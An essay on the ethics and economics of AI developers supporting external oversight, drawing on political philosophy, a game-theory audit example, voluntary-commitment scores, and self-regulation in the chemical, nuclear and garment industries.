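The encyclopedia recommends first asking why people fail to comply. If a developer's rivals skip tests for fear of losing customers, the developer should support a rule that binds every company. If they don't know how to run the tests, it could do more good by sharing its methods. If they doubt that the danger exists, it should publish its evidence. Supporting an oversight body is therefore only one way to meet a second-order responsibility, and sometimes not the best. But one difference between AI and climate change strengthens the case for oversight. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions fairly well, but unless somebody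 examines the models, it may be impossible to know whether an AI developer is failing to comply at all.

*The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (Caney 2016) lists six responses when others do not do their part. One can settle for a less ambitious target, take on more of the work, accept policies that burden third parties, let the victims impose burdens on those at fault, sacrifice other moral ideals, or change the incentives so that more people do their part in future. Most of these determine who will suffer from the failure. Only the last aims to prevent it, and a common testing rule would change AI developers' incentives in this way.

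Caney argues that the right response for an agent depends on how much it has compared with what it is entitled to, and on its power and opportunities. Some opportunities are brief. For example, it is much easier to replace a coal plant with something cleaner when the plant is due to close anyway. American developers may have such an opportunity in early 2027, when a new Congress meets and the FRONTIER Act is likely to return in a different form. Detailed advice on how to test models would be more useful while legislators are still drafting the bill than after they have passed or abandoned it.

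A company has no authority to tax or punish its rivals, so it would mostly have to meet second-order responsibilities by helping those that have it. This help can be self-serving, since a large developer may sincerely support a rule that would also ruin small competitors. Second-order responsibilities can also be negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a duty not to thwart efforts to deal with climate change, and notes that fossil fuel and electricity companies have gone to considerable lengths to thwart such efforts.

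### Why developers in particular?

If everyone has a natural duty to further just institutions, it applies to dentists as well as AI developers. Wettstein would single out developers for their political power. Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, gave a broader account in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), using the example of sweatshops. Shoppers look for low prices, brands look for cheap suppliers, and factory owners try to keep their contracts. Most of them follow accepted rules, but together they sustain a system that leaves garment workers badly paid and unsafe, which Young called structural injustice. She argued that everyone who takes part in such a system shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, even if they are not to blame for it.

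Young proposed four criteria for working out what each participant should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. She did not apply them to AI, but they are instructive when applied to a large lab, a small start-up that builds products on other companies' models, and a university research group.

Power is influence over the process that produces the injustice. The large lab has far more of it than the others. It decides who may examine its unreleased models, and its choices affect its rivals, as when OpenAI promised to have embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. The start-up can ask its supplier for an independent audit, but the supplier will probably ignore it unless many other customers ask too. The university group cannot give anyone access to a frontier model, but it can invent better tests and train the people who will run them.

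Young says that people who benefit from an unjust system have privilege. She thought they should do more to change it, partly because they can adapt to a new system without serious hardship. A large lab benefits from weak oversight because it saves time and can judge its own work, and it could afford strict testing. The start-up benefits a little, through cheaper and earlier models, but a few months' delay might bankrupt it. Most university researchers gain nothing from weak oversight, unless a developer pays for their work or their computers.

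Young's criterion of interest gives the two weaker organisations, the start-up and the university group, more reason to demand oversight than their size would suggest. Young thought that the victims of an injustice have the greatest interest in ending it, and therefore share the responsibility for doing so. The large lab's interests are mixed, since an accident at a rival could hurt it, but so could an inspector's report on its own models. The start-up would like to know whether the model it depends on is safe. University researchers want access to the models for their own studies, and a catastrophe would harm them along with everyone else.

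Collective ability means being able to use an organisation that already exists. The large lab can work through the Frontier Model Forum and the meetings that the White House accord requires. A start-up may belong to a trade association, which could ask suppliers for audits on behalf of hundreds of customers. Academics run conferences and journals, which could refuse to publish a test unless its makers disclose who funded it.

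On this account, the large lab should open its models, pay and organise. The start-up has to do much less, perhaps only sign a joint request and not oppose reasonable rules. The university group mainly owes expertise. A small company that trains a dangerous model of its own would be in a different position, because it would control access to that model.

The political theorist Maeve McKeown revised Young's account to give more weight to power. McKeown distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice, as *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) explains. Pure injustice arises from the acceptable behaviour of many people who intend no harm. Injustice is avoidable if powerful agents could change the structure but do not, as when a rich state fails to end homelessness. It is deliberate if powerful agents maintain the structure for their own gain, as when multinational companies threaten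 to leave a country in order to keep wages low. In the last two cases, McKeown holds that the powerful have a moral responsibility to change the structure.

Branford and Kraft apply this to AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models. They cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, nearly half of which came with no justification or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Well-funded labs create many of the most popular benchmarks and gain prestige and customers from high scores. Branford and Kraft believe that most people involved mean well, but they consider the injustice avoidable because influential labs could change the system and so far have not.

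One of their examples concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created with OpenAI's money. The two organisations kept the arrangement secret until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model along with an impressive FrontierMath score. OpenAI had promised not to train the model on the problems, but only verbally. This looks more like an ordinary failure of openness than a structural injustice, and OpenAI could easily have avoided it by disclosing the funding and putting the promise in writing.

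The main injustice Branford and Kraft describe is to smaller labs, neglected groups of researchers, and users whom biased tests overlook, not to potential victims of a catastrophe. Their argument extends only partly to oversight in general. Limited access to frontier models is avoidable in McKeown's sense, because each large lab could widen access to its own models now. It is less clear that developers could avoid the absence of a regulator, since no company can pass a law.

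### When a government does not act

Ivar Kolstad's *Human rights and assigned duties* starts from the common view that protecting the public is the government's job. Kolstad describes an unconditional duty not to undermine the division of moral labour, and conditional duties that depend on how a society divides it. If the state and the others responsible for people's rights fail, companies can acquire back-up duties to protect or fulfil those rights themselves.

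A duty to create missing institutions is easiest to accept where a government has collapsed or has no money. The United States government has plenty of power and money but has mostly not used them to regulate frontier AI. Whether this lack of regulation counts as a failure depends on how it came about.

If a legislature hears the evidence, debates a testing law and rejects it because it honestly considers the risk acceptable, it has exercised the public authority that Kant wanted people to accept. Companies that responded by imposing a private testing regime on the whole industry would be overruling the legislature, much as Friedman feared. By contrast, when AI bills stalled in the House after clearing committee, Congress had made no decision about whether Americans needed protection. In a third case, White House officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards first, which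 was closer to assigning the companies a task than to neglecting one.

A developer can still do a good deal when a government has deliberately decided not to regulate. Outside testing is not forbidden just because no law requires it, and Anthropic did not overrule anyone when it gave METR access. A government can also violate people's rights by deliberate choice, not only by neglect. If people are entitled to protection from dangerous models, they are still entitled to it after a vote against providing it.

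Developers therefore still seem to have a limited back-up duty when the government chooses not to act. The duty covers what a developer can do with its own models, money and staff, and it includes giving legislators the evidence they would need to reconsider. It does not entitle a company to impose obligations on others. A developer that helped cause the government's inaction, for instance by lobbying against every bill, can hardly cite that inaction as the public's considered decision.

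Back-up duties should also shrink when somebody else takes over the work. The AI Office can already evaluate models that companies offer in Europe, so developers may have less to arrange for those models. If Congress gave CAISI the money and staff to test every frontier model, developers could stop paying others for the same tests. Until then, developers may meet a back-up duty better by helping CAISI become competent than by building a permanent substitute.

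### Objections to a duty to build institutions

One objection is that nobody has a right to any particular institution. *Justice and Assistance* (Valentini 2009) explains how duties of justice differ from duties of assistance. People usually think that duties of justice correspond to somebody's rights, that others may enforce them, and that they still hold when they become burdensome. Duties of assistance lack these features. If Jane and John sponsor some children abroad, they fulfil a duty, but those children had no right to their help, and the couple could have given the money to a different charity.

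The organisation that wrote to the developer is in the same position as those children. But people can have a right to protection without a right to a particular protector, just as a defendant has a right to a fair trial but not to a particular judge. The lack of any means of enforcement also doesn't show that there is no right. Valentini gives the example of medical staff who refuse to treat part of the population while the authorities do nothing. The patients cannot enforce their claim to treatment, but we would still call this unjust.

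If there is no such right, a duty of beneficence might still require the developer to help. In the later article about the boulder, Valentini argues that this duty can require people to support institutional reform when that is clearly the most effective way to help those in need. If the developer's duty were one of beneficence rather than based on a right, the public would owe the developer gratitude, and a compulsory levy on developers would be harder to justify.

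The philosopher A. John Simmons raised a related worry about organisations that impose themselves on people. He imagined that an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers in Montana, which treats its members fairly, sends him a demand for dues. Simmons thought he would owe it nothing. Waldron agreed, but only because justice does not require anyone to give philosophers extra help. If the institute effectively helped homeless people who were entitled to more than they were getting, and was the only organisation doing so, Waldron thought we might have to pay, though he admitted that this conclusion is uncomfortable.

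An AI evaluator falls somewhere between the two institutes. It may serve a purpose that justice requires, but other organisations serve that purpose too. The developer may therefore turn it down and support another.

When everyone owes a duty, it may seem that no one in particular does. Boot, in *Subsistence Needs and Individual Duties*, argues that until institutions match particular people in need with particular people who must help, most of what individuals owe the global poor is a duty of virtue, which nobody can claim as a right. Boot recalls Cicero's remark that one person's resources are limited while the people in need are countless. This problem is much smaller for access to an unreleased model, because only its developer can give it. Boot's argument may still apply to money and political support, where nobody can yet demand a definite amount from a particular developer. But developers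 would still have a duty of virtue to contribute, and an institution could later set the amount.

Finally, reasonable people disagree about which institution would be just, but sometimes more than one option is fair and the important thing is to pick one. Waldron compares this to choosing whether to drive on the left or the right. A self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA and a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration might both protect the public well enough. If so, a developer that prefers one should not resist the other.

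But the dispute over AI is often about whether to have any new institution at all. Huang, for example, thinks that no new laws are needed. Kant would have answered that people need a public way of reaching decisions because they sincerely disagree. Waldron adds that most of us think a political institution must settle such disagreements by some form of voting to be just. This suggests that developers should support a fair process for choosing an institution, rather than the design they like best. They may argue for that design, but they should give legislators the evidence against it as well as the evidence for it, and comply if they lose.

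Every plausible overseer will need honest records of past incidents, people who know how to test models, and practice in examining models without leaking confidential information. A developer that dislikes SAFA, CAISI and the FRONTIER Act can start providing these before anyone has settled which of the three should prevail.

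## Are collective institutions more effective than developers acting alone?

A developer can keep honest records and train testers without waiting for anyone else. There is little reason to build an institution covering the whole industry unless it would protect people better than separate efforts of this kind. In "Mediating Duties" (1988), an article about who must secure human rights worldwide, Henry Shue gave an influential argument that shared institutions do protect people better.

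The online summary *Shue, Henry. "Mediating Duties"* (2021) explains Shue's reasoning that everyone can refrain from harming everyone else, but no one person can feed all the world's hungry children, so people have to divide the work. The task is also so large that separate contributions achieve very little until somebody organises them. An institution can stop ten donors from feeding the same village while the next one starves. It can also employ specialists and find people on another continent whom no single donor would have reached. Shue wanted existing international organisations, including transnational companies, to redirect part of their resources to this work.

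Overseers of AI face problems similar to those in the article, though the article is not about AI. Without coordination, five evaluators might all test whether the same famous model can help with cyberattacks while nobody tests a less famous one. Few people know enough about both biology and AI to judge whether a model could help somebody make a virus, and it would be wasteful for every developer to hire its own experts. The hardest problem is that a developer, however much it spends, cannot inspect a rival's unreleased model without the rival's permission.

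### From "works better" to "ought to build"

An institution can be more effective than separate efforts even if no one has a duty to build it. For example, forty musicians can play a symphony that none of them could play alone, but they wrong no one if they choose not to.

The missing premise is roughly that anyone who must pursue a goal must also cooperate with others if this would serve the goal much better without an unreasonable burden. De Haan (2022), in *Cooperative duties of efficiency and efficacy*, imagines two fire brigades, each protecting its own city from a wildfire, while a small town between the cities has no protection. If each brigade could spare a few crews, and together these crews could save the town, the brigades ought to cooperate. Unlike the musicians, the brigades were already responsible for protecting people from fires.

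De Haan adds that an agent must consider the time and money cooperation takes, and that some partners are too corrupt to work with. An agent that helped cause a problem has more reason to work on it than on another problem, even if its help would achieve more there. The effort must also have a sufficient chance of success. That chance can be lower when a great deal is at stake, but must be higher when a failed attempt would do damage or draw people away from work that already helps. If all this favours cooperation, the agent has a *pro tanto* duty to cooperate, which only stronger duties can override. It must look for the best partners, prepare to work with them, and then do its part.

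Cooperation does not always require a new organisation. Two fire brigades can fight a single fire by talking on the radio, but they need a permanent organisation if fires keep breaking out and a fast response depends on having the right engines in the right places. Frontier AI resembles the recurring fires, because developers release new models every few months and each needs testing. De Haan also recommends breaking up a problem that is too big to tackle whole. For example, American developers could begin with common tests of whether models help people build biological weapons, and leave a worldwide treaty for later.

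The efficiency argument, however, applies only to goals a developer already has. A developer that accepts only negative duties aims to make its own models safe. Efficiency gives it a reason to share tests with its rivals if this would make its own models safer, but no reason to care whether anyone examines its rivals' models. That would require adding a natural duty of justice or a duty of beneficence to the argument. Even then, the argument doesn't show how much any one developer must do. Mieth, writing about global injustice, suspects that people who push for better institutions often do more than their duty.

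### Five developers and an audit

Developers that all want better oversight may still fail to produce it. A collective action problem is a situation in which all would gain if all cooperated, but each has reason not to. Suppose that five developers must each decide whether to pay for an outside audit. An audit costs its developer 4. It gives every developer, including the one that paid, a benefit of 1.5, perhaps because it uncovers a fault that all their models share. A developer's result then depends on how many of the others audit:

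| Other developers that audit | Result if it audits | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6 |

In every row, the developer gains 2.5 by not auditing, because it saves 4 and gives up only 1.5. If all five reason this way, nobody audits and each gets 0, although each would have got 3.5 if all had audited.

A penalty greater than 2.5 can solve the problem. With a penalty of 3, for example, a developer that skips its audit while the others do theirs gets 3 instead of 6, so it does better by auditing and getting 3.5. Even a purely selfish developer could therefore vote for a rule that would punish it for skipping audits.

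Now suppose an audit costs only 1 when all five developers take part, because they can share test equipment and keep one team of specialists busy all year. Each developer gets 7.5 in benefits and pays 1, which leaves 6.5. Skipping the audit would leave it with 6, so it has no reason to drop out and nobody needs to threaten it.

A developer does need assurance that the others will take part. If they all audit, it gains 0.5 by auditing too. If even one drops out, the cost goes back to 4, and auditing leaves the developer 2.5 worse off than skipping. Auditing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of full participation is above five in six. If the four rivals decide independently, each would have to be about 96 per cent likely to audit. A penalty of only 1 for skipping the audit would lower the required chance of full participation to one in two.

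An institution can therefore help without harsh penalties, as long as it lowers the cost of audits and shows each developer what the others are doing. These numbers are invented and leave out the public, which has the most to gain from an audit. Counting the public's gain would strengthen the moral case for auditing but would not change what a selfish developer does.

### What developers have done on their own

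In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to let outsiders test their models. Each company decided how to keep its commitments, no agency checked whether it did, and there was no penalty for doing nothing.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

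The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored between 37 and 47, and Apple came last with 13. The differences between commitments were just as large:

| Commitment | Average score |
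|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 35% |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% or 23% |

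The last score depends on Palantir, which gets zero in the paper's text but full marks in one of its tables. The top score is also less impressive than it looks, because companies that made no sound or images still received the points.

Companies scored poorly on the commitments closest to external oversight. Only half published evidence that outsiders had red-teamed their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government, by giving its AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to their models.

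Wang and colleagues measured only what companies disclosed about their conduct. A company may protect its model weights well and have good reason not to explain how. The researchers also could not tell whether companies had changed anything because of their promises, and the scores are almost two years old. The low scores therefore show that an outsider could not tell in 2024 whether the companies had kept their promises, but they do not prove that most companies broke them.

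The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 for the other companies. They were also among the first to sign the commitments, and early signers generally scored higher. Companies that take safety seriously may be more likely to join an industry body, so the gap does not establish that membership makes developers more careful.

#### Anthropic's delay

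In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the delay to its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

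Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The difference comes mainly from the length of the wait. The advantage of a law is that a company that waits 60 days doesn't have to fear that its rivals aren't waiting at all.

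All these estimates concern the pace of AI development, not oversight. An evaluator with good access could find a serious fault during those six weeks, even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later than they otherwise would have. So the small effect on pace is no reason to think that one developer's support for oversight is useless.

The delay does illustrate why voluntary acts need outside checks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk. The best evidence for this voluntary act therefore depends on a public institution that can punish false statements.

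A single developer can also influence others. Amodei writes that he asked new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down, and that after a few did, other companies became much more interested in the practice. Thezvi, who quotes this, likes the idea but worries that people who want a job at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about such practices. Rivals can also respond to one another directly. Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators came on the same day as Amodei's essay, too soon for a recruit to have prompted it.

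### Three industries that tried

Other industries have more experience of policing themselves, and their records suggest that a collective institution can do much better than companies acting alone but may also do no better.

#### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and by 1990 only 14 per cent thought well of it. In 1989 the industry's main trade association had launched Responsible Care, which all members had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes set no limits on pollution. Members set their own targets, graded their own progress and sent the results to the association. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member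 for failing to comply.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's total with the amount expected for a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

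Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement became statistically insignificant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study therefore doesn't establish that Responsible Care made its members worse, but it found no sign that the program helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, and after 1990 the improvement sped up only among non-members.

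In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) names three ways self-regulation programmes go wrong. In adverse selection, the worst companies join to improve their image. In moral hazard, members adopt the rules on paper but don't make the effort to follow them. Free riders benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Membership can also make companies harder to tell apart, so careless ones can go unnoticed.

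The data have weaknesses. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more honestly, and the study did not measure accidents or workers' safety. The industry also had an answer. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman said that the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verified. King believes that the research helped to bring about improvements of this kind, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

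This is the closest thing to a direct test of Shue's claim, because the non-members acted on their own. Members of an institution that neither inspected nor punished did no better than non-members.

#### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within six months, American utilities had formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Wallace's *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011). INPO evaluates plants, trains staff, analyses past incidents and helps struggling plants. Most of its inspectors have run reactors.

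INPO puts pressure on plants mainly through their chief executives. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* describes a closed session each year where INPO shows the executives a ranking of their companies from best to worst. INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC shut down one of the plants.

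The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote the main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and judged the organization a surprising success. The title refers to the industry's sense that one company's accident could ruin all the others. The danger was partly financial, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, requires every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO, says that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, although membership is voluntary in theory.

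American plants ran for about 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have since run for more than 4,000 without another accident on that scale. The record is impressive, but one accident is too few to establish how dangerous the plants used to be. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and because every utility joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare with. Much of the praise also comes from people who worked in the industry, including James Ellis, a former head of INPO. In his talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), he asked why the industry's self-regulation works and why nobody can replicate it.

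#### Clothing factories

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of whom made clothes for foreign brands. Auditors for some of those brands had visited factories in the building without reporting that it was unsafe. Weeks later, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers.

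Its engineers inspected every factory, published what they found and set deadlines for repairs. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused. The agreement was legally binding on the brands, and unions could take them to arbitration, which they did twice. In one case the brand settled for $2.3 million. By 2018, factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the dangers found in the first inspections, though most were behind schedule.

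The Accord's own engineers counted the repairs, and nobody knows how many would have happened without it. A rival group of mostly North American brands, which gave unions much less power, reported a similar share of repairs. In both programmes, engineers inspected the factories, and a factory that refused to make repairs lost its customers. The similar results suggest that these features mattered more than the threat of arbitration.

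### Which of these conditions hold in AI?

INPO and the Accord both had inspectors and a way to penalize those who ignored them, while Responsible Care at first had neither. Its members' fortunes were somewhat linked, since the public blamed every chemical company for Bhopal. But they wanted a better reputation, which they could get through publicity as well as through cleaner factories, whereas a nuclear operator that feared paying for another plant's meltdown had a reason to want that plant to be safe.

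Inspection of frontier AI has begun. METR's staff at Anthropic have access that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme never gave anyone, and the EU's AI Office can demand to evaluate models. But most developers have no such inspectors, and it is harder to know what to measure in AI than in chemicals. King and Lenox noted that the industry they studied was one of the most measured, in a country with strict reporting rules. Nobody publishes yearly figures for how dangerous each AI model is, so a failing programme could look successful for years.

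Sanctions are largely missing in the United States. No law backs the White House accord or the planned SAFA, and companies may hesitate to punish one another for fear of antitrust law. INPO could rely on the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", but CAISI has no power to stop a release. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered recommending an INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman insisted that such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

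The Accord is more encouraging for AI, because its main sanction did not come from a government. Clothing brands could discipline factories because factories needed their orders. AI developers similarly depend on large business customers and on the cloud companies that rent them computers. These companies could impose a serious penalty without a new law by refusing to deal with any developer that turned inspectors away. Some cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also develop AI models, so they would sometimes be disciplining competitors.

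AI developers have only a partial interest in preventing one another's accidents. A catastrophe caused by one would probably bring severe restrictions on all. Amodei treated the attack on Hugging Face as every frontier company's problem, as nuclear executives came to see Three Mile Island. But a smaller AI accident might send the careless developer's customers to its rivals, whereas regulation shielded most utilities from competition at the time of Three Mile Island. A law could give developers a stronger common interest by making them jointly liable for the largest disasters, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor operators.

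The small number of frontier developers also helps. In the five-developer example, each needed to be confident about only four others, and four companies are much easier to watch than the roughly 180 that belonged to the chemical association.

### When one body is worse than several

A single institution can make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose five developers are each about to release a model with the same new kind of danger, and any given test has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If all five rely on one common test, there is a 20 per cent chance that nobody notices the danger. If they use five independent tests but keep the results to themselves, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one developer misses the danger and releases its model. If they use five independent tests and share the results, the chance that all five miss the danger is about 1 in 3,000.

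Real tests are never fully independent, because evaluators read the same papers and borrow one another's methods. Still, the example suggests that an oversight body should require testing and share the results, but be slow to prescribe a single method. The Tuck School of Business article similarly notes that successful programmes in other industries have had forums for changing their own rules.

Institutions can also be slow. INPO and the Accord formed within months, but only after a reactor meltdown and a building collapse, respectively. Responsible Care took almost five years after Bhopal. An industry that cooperates only after a disaster is badly placed to prevent the first one, which in AI might be the worst. A lone developer can act sooner. Anthropic let in METR's team about a month after Amodei's September essay, while SAFA was still only a plan.

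Even a successful institution may not attract newcomers. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several start-ups that want to build new kinds of reactor are reluctant to join, according to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. These start-ups did not exist at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and they may see INPO as meant for a different sort of business. A start-up that trains its first dangerous AI model could feel the same about a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic designed.

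Developers abroad are a larger gap, since an American body could approve every American model and know nothing about a dangerous one in China. Many people fear that strict oversight at home would hand China the lead, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this fear is exaggerated. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held back each new model for longer to test it, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from it. Lifland is less optimistic, because he thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows without an international agreement. But he is talking about slowing AI down, and a few weeks of outside testing would use up very little of that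 lead.

A body that controls access to a market can regulate companies that would never join a voluntary association. The EU's AI Office has this power over developers that offer their most capable models in Europe, whether they are based in Hangzhou or San Francisco. It has much less power over a developer that keeps its best model for internal use, and frontier companies increasingly use their newest models for their own research before selling them.

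## How much cost must a developer bear, and what if others do not pay?

Even a well-designed oversight body burdens the developers that support it, because inspectors need salaries, computers and access. Most people think a heavy enough burden can cancel a duty to help. They disagree about how heavy it has to be, and about whether one company must do more because another does less.

### How burdens limit duties

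In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would only muddy our clothes, so we ought to do it. Singer drew a principle from such cases: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to. Taken strictly, this means well-off people must keep giving until another gift would cause them and their families as much suffering as it relieved. Singer also offered a weaker version, which requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we would sacrifice nothing morally significant. This version lets people stop giving much sooner, but they should still give away money they would otherwise spend replacing clothes that keep them warm.

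Singer's strong principle, which he applied to individuals and famine relief, would also be very demanding for an AI developer. A $1 million test that lowered the chance of a disaster killing ten million people by only one in a million would save ten lives on average. A company with billions in the bank could pay for the test without sacrificing anything comparable, so the principle would require it to do so, and to keep paying for such tests until it had little left to spare.

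Rawls was more lenient. He thought people have a duty to further new institutions only when the burden on them isn't too great, but he didn't say how much is too much.

The common view is that cost matters far less for negative duties (duties not to harm) than for duties to help. A driver must brake for a pedestrian even if he will be late and lose his job, but few people would say that he must give up his job to help a stranger. Similarly, a developer must hold back a dangerous model even if this costs it billions, but it need not give billions to evaluators. How much a developer must spend on oversight therefore depends largely on which duty the support fulfils. If it needs an impartial check to be reasonably sure that its own model is safe, the price is a poor excuse for skipping the check, though a much better one for not helping someone examine a rival's model.

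Lichtenberg suspects that the common view appeals to people largely because of examples in which avoiding harm is easy, such as not robbing anyone. Harms that many people or companies cause together are much harder to avoid. Having caused a danger gives someone an extra reason to help, but it may add only a little if the reason to rescue a stranger is already very strong.

Lichtenberg (2010), in *Oughts and Cans*, rejects the view that morality "demands what it demands", whatever people are capable of, and thinks that a rule such as giving away 10 per cent of one's income suggests a precision that moral theory can't supply. But Lichtenberg starts from the premise that it is wrong not to relieve suffering when we could do so without significant cost, and thinks it safe to say that people who earn more than $100,000 a year owe at least a few per cent, barring special circumstances. The same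 goes for developers, if they have a positive duty at all. No one can show that a company owes evaluators 0.3 per cent of its revenue rather than 0.4, but a company that could easily afford to help and gave nothing would be failing in its duty.

### What support actually costs

Money is the easiest cost to measure. CNBC (2026) reported that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and raised commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. Donors often spread commitments over several years, so they are not the same as yearly income. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists in October 2024, which is more than METR's total contributions that year.

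These sums are tiny beside what developers spend. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion. At that rate, it spent $71 million every 32 hours. Anthropic breaks down its costs slightly differently, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026) reports that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus. At that rate, it took in $71 million about every nine hours.

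Singer made a similar comparison in 1972, between the £14.75 million that Britain had given to refugees from East Bengal and the £275 million it had already spent on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Such a comparison makes it hard to claim that one can't afford to give, though it doesn't establish how much anyone owes. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story. If OpenAI and Anthropic each gave 0.1 per cent of their revenue at these recent rates, they would raise about $117 million a year.

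Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to contribute. Both have made large losses despite their revenue, but Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. A small developer with a few months' money left could reasonably say that it can't afford to contribute.

More funding does not automatically produce more evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree, especially because AI companies' pay has risen so fast. Developers therefore unintentionally raise the cost of their own oversight whenever they outbid an evaluator for an engineer.

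Developers also have to give up some of their employees' time. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, and the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Somebody at OpenAI had to find those answers and decide what the company was willing to disclose.

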